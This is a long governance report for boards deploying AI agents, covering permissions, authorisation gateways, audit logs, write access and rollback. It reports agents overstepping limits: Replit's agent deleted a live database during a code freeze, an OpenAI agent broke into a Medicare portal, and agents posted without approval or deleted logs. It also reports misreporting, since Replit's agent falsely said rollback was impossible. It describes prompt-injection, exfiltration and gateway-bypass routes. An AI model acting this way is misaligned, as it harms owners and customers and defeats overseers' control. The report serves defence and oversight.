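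Compared with granting all 15 permissions every time, a fixed limit for each department removed 27.9% of the weighted exposure. Adding the classifier raised the reduction to 84.4%, but the combined system withheld at least one necessary permission in 23 of the 100 tasks. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should withhold a necessary permission in fewer than 10% of tasks, and no version met the full standard. A general-purpose model, Claude Haiku 4.5, withheld something necessary in only 11 tasks but granted something unnecessary in 42, against 23 for the trained classifier. The 84.4% figure overstates the benefit because it includes permissions that the system was wrong to remove. No agent carried out the tasks, and a real one might have found a way to work without some of the missing permissions.

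The remaining remedy is an authorisation gateway, a separate program that decides whether each tool call may take effect. In the strongest arrangement, only the gateway holds the credentials for the sensitive system. The agent sends a request to the gateway, which determines whose authority applies and checks the details against a policy that the agent can't edit. If the request passes, the gateway obtains a credential and forwards the request to the system.

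*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) addresses the confused deputy problem. Every user message is signed with that user's secret key, and every tool call must quote the latest verified message. Text on a web page saying "the owner has approved this" therefore doesn't change whose permissions apply.

Kodathala first gave 15 models eight attack scenarios without the gateway. Among the models that completed the evaluation, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%, and the most expensive model refused only half. With the gateway, no attack succeeded on any model. Kodathala designed the gateway around the same collection of incidents that supplied the attacks, so the result shows that the rules work as written but is weaker evidence about unfamiliar attacks. On a separate set of banking tasks, the gateway blocked all seven calls that attackers had induced, but also blocked one legitimate first payment. A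 defence that marks untrusted text for the model let two attacks through. These numbers are small, but they include the legitimate payment that was blocked. When a team reports only the attacks it stopped, a board should also ask how many legitimate actions were blocked.

A gateway works only if the model has no other route to the system. When Kodathala left two agent programs' built-in shell, file and web tools switched on, the model used those tools and never used the gateway. In *KedgeFlow*, He and Yu (2026) say that an organisation has to list and restrict every other route, including inherited tokens, remote sessions and helper agents.

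The gateway also has to check the exact request. He and Yu describe an agent that has permission to take a test server out of service but uses that permission in a request naming a production database server. Their gateway rejects the request because each permission is valid only once, for one action on one target. They tested this only against a mock target, and when they deliberately wrote a permissive policy, the gateway let a harmful change through. Excess privileges therefore still have to be removed correctly, because a gateway enforces whatever policy it has.

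### Testing the agent's real permissions

The board tests for excessive privileges by trying the forbidden call with the agent's real credentials. The coding-agent rule in the previous section applies this test to deletion, and the same test works for any permission on the excess list.

For the order-status agent, an engineer would try to refund, change and delete a dummy order, and should send the requests directly instead of through the agent. If the agent declined to delete the order, that would show only that the model declined on that occasion. The receiving service or the gateway has to reject the requests.

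A request may also fail because of a typing error or a broken connection, rather than because the agent lacks permission. To avoid passing every agent on a badly written test, the engineer should send the same request with an administrator's credential and confirm that it works.

If the design includes a gateway, the engineer should repeat the forbidden calls through each of the agent's other tools, because Kodathala's gateway lost control of calls made that way. Kodathala and Yu also tested requests whose details had changed after approval. The engineer can also repeat an allowed call after the task ends to confirm that it fails. A large cloud account has too many combinations to test them all, so the team should start with the calls that could do the most damage.

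### When the task is open-ended

A team may object that it can't list an agent's permissions in advance, since much of the appeal of an agent is that nobody has to spell out the steps. The evidence partly supports this. Noyan's classifier made mistakes on short, clearly written tasks with only 15 permissions to choose from, and real work is messier. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that an attacker might also influence the description that software uses to work out the permissions. In *ZeroGate*, a company's study of its own system for approving exact actions ahead of time, Wang (2026) concedes that the system can't safely approve the next call in a conversation when nobody yet knows what the call will contain.

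A board can decide what an agent must never do without an exact list of the permissions it needs. Nobody can predict every file that a coding agent will open while it fixes a test, but it obviously doesn't need to delete the production database. Perfect scoping is unrealistic, but that is a weak reason to keep the few permissions that could ruin the company.

The agent can request access that is neither clearly necessary nor clearly forbidden. In an example from *Lingering Authority*, a coding agent has to carry a timeout setting from one file into another. It starts with access to the first file and its test. The task's rules let it request the second file when it gets that far, and it loses access to that file when the step closes. It can't invent a rule to open anything else.

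If 23 of every hundred tasks stall on such requests, as in Noyan's test, and each takes a person five minutes to sort out, the team spends almost two hours per hundred tasks. That is manageable for a team that runs a hundred tasks a week, but not for one that runs a hundred an hour. The busier team could approve common low-risk permissions in advance so that its people have time to review the dangerous ones.

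Some teams will say they can't rule out any privilege because the agent might one day need to delete production data. The board should keep the agent on a disposable copy of the system until the team can say what the agent's job is.

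## Missing audit logs

An agent with only the permissions it needs can still pay the wrong supplier. Finding that payment afterwards requires an audit log, and many teams mistake other records for one.

Engineers keep debugging logs to find faults in software. These logs may record error messages and timings without showing who received a payment, and an engineer can usually switch them off or delete old entries to save space. A chat transcript contains the messages between the user and the agent, but it may leave out the tool calls. An agent's own account of its actions, like the PocketOS "confession", is text that the model produces afterwards.

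Most agents also leave a record of their runs, usually written by the harness, the program that runs the agent and calls tools for it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. The best three had a log that only accepts new entries, but the framework itself wrote it. The researchers used language models from two vendors to examine the frameworks, and their human spot check didn't cover this question, so the count could be slightly off.

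### What one entry has to contain

A reviewer should be able to reconstruct an action without asking the people involved. Here are two invented entries for the same payment.

| Field | Good entry | Useless entry |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 September 2026, 10:02:14 UTC | 14 September |
| Agent | invoice-agent, version 2.4 | finance-service |
| User | P. Shah, accounts | – |
| Approver | M. Ortiz at 10:01:50, approval 5531, for this payee and amount | "Approved" |
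| Action | Create payment | Payment tool called |
| Arguments | $4,800.00 to account 2207, invoice 8841 | – |
| Result | Bank accepted, reference 77120 | Success |
| Correlation identifier | pay-1093 | – |

The useless entry is accurate, but it leaves out the arguments, the details in the request that determine its effect, so a reviewer couldn't tell from it whether the money went to the wrong account. The correlation identifier is a label included in the log entries of every system that handles the payment, so that a reviewer can match them. The entry for an action that overwrites data also needs the old value, or a pointer to it. Refused requests need entries too, so that reviewers can spot an agent that keeps trying to delete a database.

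Published standards don't always require this much. Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that a draft on agent identity from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, lists seven minimum audit fields. They include the requested action but not its arguments. A log could therefore meet the draft's minimum without showing who received the money.

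### Checking the claim that everything is logged

A team will tell its board that every action is logged. According to Zhao, nobody can check a claim like this until it specifies four things:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and period it covers
- the records that would settle it, and who writes each one
- the rule for deciding

For the payment agent, the claim might become "every payment the agent made in September has an entry with its payee and amount, and the entries match the bank's statement". The records then support the claim, contradict it, or leave it undecidable. Zhao has not tested the method on a real agent, and the records in the worked example are invented. The method still suits a board well, because the team has to commit to what counts as proof before anyone looks at the results.

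### Completeness

A log is complete if it has an entry for every action, but nobody can tell whether a log is complete just by reading it. Suppose an agent sends three emails, one of them without a person's approval, and its log omits the unapproved one. That log is identical to the log of an agent that sent only the two approved emails. A reviewer who reads only the logs has to reach the same verdict on whether each agent complied, and will be wrong about one of them.

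Zhao proves that if the people running an agent could leave out a violation without changing any independent record, no rule that avoids wrong verdicts can conclude that the agent complied. The proof assumes that these people may omit actions but don't invent them, and that independent records are accurate. Proving a violation is easier. For example, one unapproved email in the mail server's log is enough if the log of approvals is complete.

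The test therefore needs a record that the agent doesn't write, such as the bank's statement. An engineer has the agent make fifty known payments and compares the log with the statement. A payment that appears only on the statement is missing from the log, while one that appears only in the log either failed or never happened. Even if all fifty match, later payments may not, so the comparison should continue daily once the agent is in use.

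The fifty should include awkward cases, because logs lose entries in those cases. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, without modification. It accepts one tool call at a time, so when the model sent several in one reply, the harness rejected them all and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This fault, or a similar one involving badly formed calls, affected 19 of 28 runs with one model. The rejected calls did no damage, but an investigator would not have known that the model had tried to make them.

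Software should compare run records with a separate ledger to detect alterations. Dai and colleagues made one careful change to each of 115 run records and asked readers whether anyone had altered them. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the clean ones. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority, flagged 37% and 10%. The researchers also kept a separate ledger of what passed between the harness and the model, and wrote a program to compare it with the run record. On a fresh set of runs, with the rules fixed beforehand, the program caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The study used fourteen coding tasks, so the exact rates may not carry over to payments, but the gap is large enough that a board shouldn't accept "our staff review the logs" as proof that the logs are complete.

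An authorisation gateway can also write the independent record, but only for the calls that pass through it.

### Attribution

The log has to record separately the agent that acted, the user it acted for, and the person who approved the action. Railway's list of actor types didn't allow for this because it left out customers' agents.

The record of who took an action can also be lost afterwards. OpenAI's status page describes a fault in its log of administrative events, such as the creation and deletion of API keys. OpenAI could recover the events but not the field that identified who performed each one, because it had not retained that data.

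Approvals need the most care because agents often record the approvals for their own actions. In Zhao's example, a firm says that a person approves every external email. One email has a confirmation from the agent's chat window, but the separate server that issues approvals has none for that recipient and attachment. Zhao counts this as a violation of the firm's policy, which requires a prior approval on that server. Even if the user did click "yes", the agent's own software wrote the confirmation, which doesn't establish which recipient and attachment the user agreed to. Even a perfect approval record can't show whether the approver understood the request.

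When several agents work together, it is harder to tell which one was responsible for an action. The five-country guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describes a case in which planning, retrieval and execution agents together approve a wrong payment, but the explanation is spread across several logs. The guidance recommends a single log for everything that passes between agents.

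To test attribution, the engineer can have two users each request a payment through the agent, with different approvers, while a third employee makes a similar payment by hand. Someone who wasn't there then has to work out from the logs alone who or what was responsible for each payment. If the agent shares an account with staff, the test will probably fail.

### Resistance to tampering

The update agent in the five-country guidance had write access to firewall logs and deleted them because an insider asked it to "clean up". The guidance recommends running agents where they have no write access to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it. Either measure would have stopped the deletion. A record of the agent's own actions, kept on another machine, would have identified the insider but would not have restored the firewall logs.

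Agents aren't the only threat, since an administrator may also want an entry to disappear. The usual protection is a hash chain, which works like this:

1. A hash function turns any text into a short code, its hash. Changing a single character changes the hash, and with a modern function nobody has a practical way to find another text with the same hash.
2. The logging system computes the hash of the first entry and stores it beside the entry.
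3. For the second entry, the system hashes the entry's text together with the first hash. It continues in this way, so each hash depends on every earlier entry.
4. An auditor repeats the calculation from the start. If somebody has changed $4,800 to $480 in the second entry, its hash no longer matches the stored one.

Someone who can rewrite the whole log can defeat a hash chain by altering an entry and recalculating every later hash, which leaves the chain consistent. Kodathala concedes that an administrator could do this to his own gateway's log unless somebody keeps the latest hash elsewhere.

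The logging system should therefore send its latest hash at regular intervals to a place that neither the agent nor the team running it can alter, such as an outside auditor's account. If someone rewrites the chain or removes earlier entries, it will no longer match the saved hash. Entries added since the last save can still be changed without detection, so saving hourly leaves up to an hour of activity unprotected.

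A hash chain can't detect an entry that was false when it was written. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to a coding tool's record, then made the tool omit the model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. The chain passed its check all 28 times. Zhao, citing the same experiment, notes that a log kept outside the tool exposed all 28 false records. A vendor's offer of "tamper-proof logs" therefore doesn't assure the board that the entries were accurate when written.

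In the test, an engineer first uses the agent's real credentials to try to edit an entry, delete one and turn logging off. The system must block all three attempts. The engineer then changes an old entry in a copy of the log and recalculates every later hash. The altered copy must fail the check against the saved hash.

### Why a missing log is a reason to stop

Suppose an agent issues 3,000 refunds in a month and nobody keeps an audit log. Four customers complain that they received too little. Customers who received too much have no reason to complain, so the company probably won't find out about those overpayments.

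Then an accountant happens to notice a refund for ten times the right amount. She can't search for others like it, because nothing links the refunds to the agent's requests. She can't reverse them without knowing which ones they are, and restoring the database wouldn't bring the money back. If the team now asks to let the agent handle 30,000 refunds a month, the board knows only that four people complained. That implies an error rate of at least 0.13%, but the true rate could be many times higher.

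A log that people wrongly believe to be complete can be worse than none. In 2025, a security researcher reported that Microsoft's Copilot assistant could summarise a file without the access appearing in the customer's audit log. Before Microsoft fixed the fault, a company checking whether a departing employee had used Copilot to read confidential files could have found no record of it and cleared the employee.

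An auditor who finds a gap in the records shouldn't report a violation, because the missing entries might not have shown one. Zhao is right to call such cases undecidable. But a board reviewing a system before launch can refuse approval without accusing anyone, so it can fail the system over the gap, as it would for any other missing evidence.

### The Medicare portal

The clearest recent example of late discovery began on the morning of 19 June 2026, Australian time, when an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the timeline from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days later, after a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services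 Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, and the agency's staff noticed the email the following afternoon. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) dates the access to 18 June and the discovery to 11 August, probably because of the time difference, and counts 84 days between the access and the email.

OpenAI's records were detailed enough for it to report by email that the model had read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. Services Australia also had logs, which its staff were still searching on 18 September to check that the agent had done nothing beyond what OpenAI reported. That same day, the minister received a briefing stating that there was "currently no evidence" of access to patient records. The reliability of that statement depends on how complete the logs were, which none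 of the published accounts establishes.

In this case the logs existed, but nobody had examined them in time. In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agrees that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government would investigate why its own systems had missed the breach. If OpenAI had deleted its June records by August, its review would have found nothing.

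Insurance Business' *Whoops, we did it again* reports that, after OpenAI's first disclosure, Anthropic found its own incidents only by manually auditing more than 140,000 evaluation runs.

Audit logs are of little use to outsiders if they aren't published. Martin (2026) reports in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* that neither side had released the agent's activity logs by 25 September, so researchers had to work from archived copies of the website. The site's code sent visitors to a guest entrance that needed no login. The researchers suggested that the agent might have just followed the site's directions, and that the files it wrote could have been routine chart images. OpenAI's email suggests otherwise, because it describes making the server carry out instructions and creating a test file. The agent may have used the guest entrance and then done more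 than an ordinary visitor would, which the logs would probably confirm or rule out.

### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which Zhao quotes, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide these systems and the organisations that use them to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months would have covered the Medicare case, but an error in annual accounts could easily take longer to discover.

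None of these duties applies yet. Zhao writes that, following an amending regulation of July 2026, the logging duty starts on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The retention duties are in the same chapter of the Act, so the same dates should apply to them.

Even after those dates, a board can't rely on the Act to supply its own rule. The Act's high-risk categories depend on the use or product, so a coding agent that can delete a company's database may fall outside them. As Zhao notes, Article 12 also doesn't specify which records would settle a claim or who must write them. A system could satisfy it with a log that only the agent's software writes. Two technical standards on logging, one international and one European, were close to completion in September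 2026 and may fill in some of the detail.

### Prevention, volume and privacy

Logs don't prevent harm. PocketOS had records of the deletion, and they didn't save the database. But a team can require the record to exist before the action happens. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes an authorisation gateway that collects evidence about the current situation and issues a signed certificate before each action. It then links the outcome to the certificate in an append-only ledger. He and Yu tested a prototype on 2,500 requests, which shows that the design runs but very little about how it would perform in a real company. They also admit that false evidence from a trusted source would get through.

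A simpler version is to refuse any action that the system can't log, but then the agent stops working whenever logging fails. That seems acceptable for payments, but much less so for an agent that keeps a hospital's servers running.

Log volume is a more practical problem. The five-country guidance warns that agents' long chains of reasoning produce very large logs, much of them repetitive. Information Age reports that OpenAI said it was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data for incidents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. A log of actions is far smaller. An agent that makes 100,000 tool calls a day, at two kilobytes per entry, produces about 73 gigabytes a year, which fits on a phone. A team can keep the action log for years and the model's reasoning for a few weeks, although the guidance also calls for monitoring the reasoning, and an investigator may later need what the team deleted.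 Few people will read even the action log, so it needs automatic comparisons and alerts.

Privacy is the hardest of these objections to answer, because the useful fields are often the personal ones. An audit log of refunds is also a list of customers and what they bought. Zhao recommends that the independent record keep only the fields needed to decide the claim, with limits on who can read them and for how long. A hash can sometimes replace the content. In the email example, the log holds a hash of each attachment, which is enough to show which document was sent without storing a second copy.

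A log that nobody may change can still accommodate deletion rights. Kodathala's gateway encrypts the sensitive parts of each entry. When someone asks for erasure, it clears the encrypted content but keeps the entry, so the hash chain stays intact. This can work only if the chain covers a hash of the content instead of the content itself. After an erasure, a reviewer can prove that a payment happened but not who received it. A company should therefore decide before launch which fields it has a legal reason to keep, and for how long.

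## Live write access

An agent with narrow privileges and a complete log can still make a bad change to a live system. The more directly it can write to production, the less likely anyone is to catch the change in time. The table lists five levels of access for an agent that manages a shop's prices.

| Level of access | What the agent can do | New failure |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | Look up prices | It leaks what it reads, or gives a wrong answer that someone acts on |
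| Propose a change | Draft a correction for an employee to enter | The employee enters a bad correction without understanding it |
| Write to a copy | Correct prices in a test database | The "copy" turns out to be the live database, or has a connection to it |
| Write to production after approval | Correct live prices once an employee clicks "approve" | The employee approves without reading, or the agent makes a different change |
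| Write to production alone | Correct live prices whenever it finds an error | Customers see a mistake before staff do, and the agent may repeat it thousands of times |

One agent can have different levels of access to different systems, so a board should record a level for each system the agent can reach.

### Harm from read-only access

In March 2026, an engineer at Meta used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The Information, which saw the incident report, writes that the agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. A second employee followed the advice. For nearly two hours, unauthorised employees could access systems containing sensitive company and user data, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating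 but said nobody had mishandled user data.

Futurism's *Panic Stations* quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed human error. The spokesperson said that the agent had only answered a question, and that the engineer who acted on the answer should have known better or made other checks. The agent never touched the systems whose data became accessible, but it had write access to the forum and posted there without permission.

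A board that looked only at the affected systems would have correctly recorded that the agent couldn't change them, but the employee who received the agent's advice could. When an agent can only advise, a person makes the change, and that person may not understand the system well enough to spot a mistake. They should have to put the agent's advice through the same review as any other change.

An attacker can also use an agent to steal data without changing any of it. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the three capabilities this takes: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker may have written, and a way to send information out. An agent that can fetch any web page has the third capability, even though fetching can look like reading, because it can request an address on the attacker's site that has the private data written into it.

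### How write access hides

Teams can mistake an agent for read-only because its tools sound harmless. In SQL, the usual language for databases, a query that starts with SELECT normally just fetches data, but it can also call a function that changes data. For example, "SELECT archive_old_orders()" would delete orders if the function was written to do that. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) therefore doesn't accept the opening word as proof that a query is read-only. The paper also reports that one suggested rating in its review treated a browser's search tool as harmless because an option to save the output to a file had been overlooked.

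A test system can also have a route to production, such as the stray token at PocketOS. Developers often set up a test system by copying the live system's settings, which may include the address of the live database or the key to the real payment service. An agent that tests a refund in that system could then refund a real customer.

### Why a tool's label proves nothing

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets a tool's supplier attach four labels to it. The harness can use them to decide whether to ask a person before running the tool.

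| Label | Question it answers | Assumed answer if missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Does the tool leave everything unchanged? | No |
| destructiveHint | Can its changes destroy something, rather than only add? | Yes |
| idempotentHint | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No |
| openWorldHint | Does it deal with outside systems or people? | Yes |

The defaults are cautious, but a supplier can override them by filling in the label. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project's own blog, warns that a tool's server can be labelled read-only and still delete the user's files. Under the standard, harnesses should not trust labels from an untrusted server. During the original discussions, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a harness could use a flag it couldn't trust, and nobody has fully answered him. In practice, most harnesses assume that a user who installs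 a server trusts it. This removes most of the protection, because a user who installs a dishonest server has been fooled into trusting it.

Even honest labels can be too crude. Waghmare and Sufi compared the labels on 481 tools with their own draft ratings of how far each tool's effects can be undone, and the two differed for 118. Those ratings are also matters of judgement, so the differences measure disagreement, not error. Labels on individual tools also don't show the risk of combining them. For example, a tool that searches email is much riskier if the agent can also post to a website.

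*L3M* (2026) describes a harness that computes each tool's risk tier from the permissions the tool holds, rather than relying on the supplier's word. A supplier can declare a tool harder to undo than its permissions imply, but not easier, and the harness won't start if any tool breaks this rule. This is much better than a label, as long as the tool has no way around its permissions. A board would still need to look at what the tiers mean. For example, fetching a web page falls into a fairly low tier because the tool can reach only named sites, even though nobody can undo the request.

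For a board, a label can help decide which tools to test first, but it can't replace trying the forbidden call.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit. Replit's AI agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the app's production database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

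Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing was to change. By SaaStr's own account, the agent received eleven warnings in capital letters. None of them could technically block a change, and SaaStr writes that Replit's platform offered no way to enforce a freeze.

The more basic fault was that the development and live versions of the app used the same database. Lemkin's team had never imagined this. The agent was supposed to be writing to a copy, but it could write only to production. Its later output said it had "panicked" when its queries came back empty, but this explanation, like the PocketOS "confession", was generated after the event.

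The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried one anyway and reported, in a post that LatestLY reproduces, that "the rollback did work". The Stack notes that Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes.

SaaStr calls the agent's answer a lie, but it also says that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. This suggests that the model instead produced a plausible answer about something it had no information on. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he now knows to challenge such claims. He could have lost the data if he had believed the answer and started rebuilding. An agent that wrongly reported, before a risky change, that a rollback would work would be even more dangerous, so a board should never accept an agent's claims about what it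 can undo without checking them.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on 20 July that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible". He said the company had begun separating development and production databases automatically and was working on a mode where the agent could plan but not change anything.

Replit's current documentation states that the agent cannot modify the production database. It reads production through a replica, a read-only copy that follows the live database with a slight delay. This is a far better control than eleven warnings, but the agent can still affect production in other ways:

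- When the user publishes the app, Replit applies the agent's changes to the structure of the development database to production as well. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test them on a copy, and waits for approval. If the user doesn't confirm that a renamed column is the same column, its data is lost.
- The agent writes the app's code, and the published app can write to production. A bug in that code could damage live data without the agent ever connecting to the database.
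- An app may use an outside database through a stored credential. Replit's separation covers the databases that Replit manages.

Copying a Replit app used to copy its database connection, so the original and the copy could share one live database. Replit shut down the last of these shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after Masad's post.

### Production mistaken for a test database

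A year after the Replit case, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Opus 5 had wiped his website's live database. He had connected the agent directly to the database and let it run commands and fix problems by itself. Antipov (2026) retells the post in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, an article for a Russian security news site.

The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing database structure, to run "migrate diff", a command that compares two versions of a structure. The command can use a "shadow" database, a disposable one that Prisma empties and rebuilds from a set of files. The agent gave the command the address of the live database to use as the shadow.

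Prisma emptied all 22 tables. Two of them weren't recreated because the outdated files it rebuilt from didn't include them. The developer lost users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools, though he could restore most of the content from backups and other sources. It was a personal project, and the only evidence is his own post.

However, the technical explanation is believable, and it shows a weakness in any rule that lets harmless-sounding commands through. "Diff" is short for "difference", and programmers normally expect a diff to change nothing. This one would have done no harm with a different address, so a check that looked only at the command's name would have missed the danger.

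### Whether live writing should be a stop in itself

Some boards may want to bar live write access altogether. A ban is easy to understand and fairly easy to test, while a conditional rule depends on three findings, about privileges, logs and rollback. If each finding is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, about one approval in seven would rest on at least one mistake. The Replit case also supports a ban, since the owners didn't know that their agent had live access and so would not have thought to check its other safeguards.

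The case against a ban on live writes is that it would treat adding a note to a support ticket the same as deleting the customer database. Companies already let employees and ordinary programs write to production under controls, so it would be odd to refuse an agent write access for a small task if it met the same controls.

A ban also means that someone else has to enter the agent's changes, and a busy employee may paste them in without reviewing them. The changes then run with the employee's privileges, which are probably wider than the agent's, and are logged under the employee's name. This could be less safe than giving the agent a narrow permission of its own.

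The conditional rule is the better default, but a ban makes sense in two situations. If the task doesn't involve production, as with a coding agent that works in staging, live access adds risk without any benefit. If a wrong action could injure people or do permanent damage, the rollback condition can't be met, so the conditional rule amounts to a ban.

### Controls on writing

The most reliable way to make an agent read-only is to have the database reject its writes. An administrator gives the agent its own login with permission to read certain tables and nothing else. This stops most attempts, but in some databases a function can run with its creator's permissions, so a SELECT query that calls one could still change data. Connecting the agent to a read-only replica prevents this. To test either setup, an engineer uses the agent's login to try an ordinary write, then a query that calls a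 function that writes to a dummy table. The database must reject both.

Read-only access should also be the default, because few people choose it. According to Model Context Protocol, only about 17% of users turn on the read-only mode that GitHub offers for its tools.

If the agent does need to change production, the team can separate planning from acting:

1. The agent, with read-only access, writes out the exact changes it wants.
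2. A program checks the list and highlights anything that deletes or overwrites data.
3. A person approves the list.
4. A separate program, which holds the write credential, makes those changes and no others. It refuses if the data has changed since the plan.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a similar division into roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". The planning step needs read-only access as well, as the Prisma case shows, because an agent would compare two structures to prepare a plan. The method suits database changes and price updates. It works less well for an agent that repairs a failing server, because each step depends on the result of the last, so the agent would need a new approval each time.

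Rate limits restrict how much an agent can change before somebody notices. If the pricing agent can change 20 prices an hour and an employee checks its work every four hours, the agent can get at most 80 prices wrong between checks. The limit has to be in the receiving system or a gateway, where the agent can't raise it. It also has to count the items affected rather than the commands, because one command can affect thousands of items. At Anthropic, an agent once tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of running programs). A safety check caught the attempt, and a cap of ten pods per command would have caught it too. Neither a rate limit nor a per-command cap helps if a single permitted action is disastrous, such as deleting the only database. The team has to block that action outright.

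### Approval by habit

Approval protects production only if the approver reads the request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people see so many requests from a coding agent that they stop paying close attention.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests are probably safe, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. The company's experiment is better evidence. A research firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen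 50 or more requests.

Anthropic also tested its "auto mode" on the same commands. In this mode, a classifier (a program that checks each tool call) replaces most human approvals. The classifier blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943.

Anthropic used the study to justify making auto mode the default. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake, and an engineer looking after a company's database would probably be more careful. But the testers did badly from the start, so reducing the number of requests may not be enough.

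The company's data from real use supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

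The classifier is not a sufficient safeguard for production. It let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

People seem to engage more with plans. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. Many of those rejections must be about design and not safety, but someone who rejects a plan has at least read some of it. This favours asking people to approve or reject one complete list of changes rather than fifty single commands.

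A board can test its own approvers by repeating the experiment. Once a month, say, the team inserts a request that looks dangerous but has no effect if approved, and records whether the approver refuses it. If approvers accept most of these requests, the board should treat the agent as one that writes to production without human review.

The board also needs to know that human approval is switched on. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Vendors can also change the settings. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans, unless someone had already set a different default. A company that had approved the tool because a person reviewed each command could have lost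 that control without deciding to. Administrators can lock the setting for the whole organisation, and a board that relies on human approval should require them to.

### Physical equipment

Operational technology is the equipment and software that control physical processes, such as pumping at a water plant. A bad command to these systems can injure people, and restoring a backup can't undo that. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* covers these systems. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published it in December 2025 with eight other agencies from the United States and six other countries.

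The guidance divides an industrial site into standard levels, from 0 (sensors and motors) up to 4 and 5 (business networks). It places language models mainly at the business levels, where they may work on data exported from the plant. Closer to the machines, AI is typically a smaller predictive model. In the control room, it detects early signs of a fault and alerts the operators, and at site level it may recommend actions to them. Some local controllers run small models directly, for tasks such as balancing loads or keeping a process in a known safe state.

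CISA and its partners present these as examples of established and potential uses, so the list doesn't forbid an agent from operating a valve. In most of the examples, however, the model reads data or proposes an action, and a person acts. A board could reasonably make that pattern a rule and bar language-model agents from writing to physical controls.

The agencies' fourth principle calls for both oversight and failsafe mechanisms, and their list of risks shows why a human operator may not be enough. False alarms from a model can distract operators and lead to further human error or needless shutdowns. Operators who depend on AI may overlook safety information that the model missed, and they may lose the skill to run the equipment by hand. If a plant's safety case depends on switching to manual control, the board should ask when the operators last practised it.

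## No way to roll back

Restoring a backup can't recall an email or undo an injury, so even with backups, a board needs to know which of an agent's actions somebody could reverse, how completely and how fast.

Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for restoring something exactly:

1. The earlier state exists in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the change.
2. The operator can write that state back with the authority it already has, without anyone else's help.
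3. No outsider has seen the changed state or acted on it.

Suppose an agent puts the wrong delivery address on a customer's order. An audit log that holds the old address meets the first requirement, but a log can't meet the other two. The second isn't met if only a manager can edit an order after checkout. The third isn't met once the courier has left with the parcel, because correcting the database won't bring the parcel back.

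The shop can still send a second parcel. This is compensation, a later action that makes up for an effect nobody can undo. Unlike restoration, it doesn't return everyone to where they started, because the shop has paid for two parcels and the customer has waited an extra week.

### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes and suggest how much freedom an agent should have with each.

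| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing changed | Reading a database record | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | All three requirements hold | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, known cost | Creating a database table, since deleting it can leave a small system table behind | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
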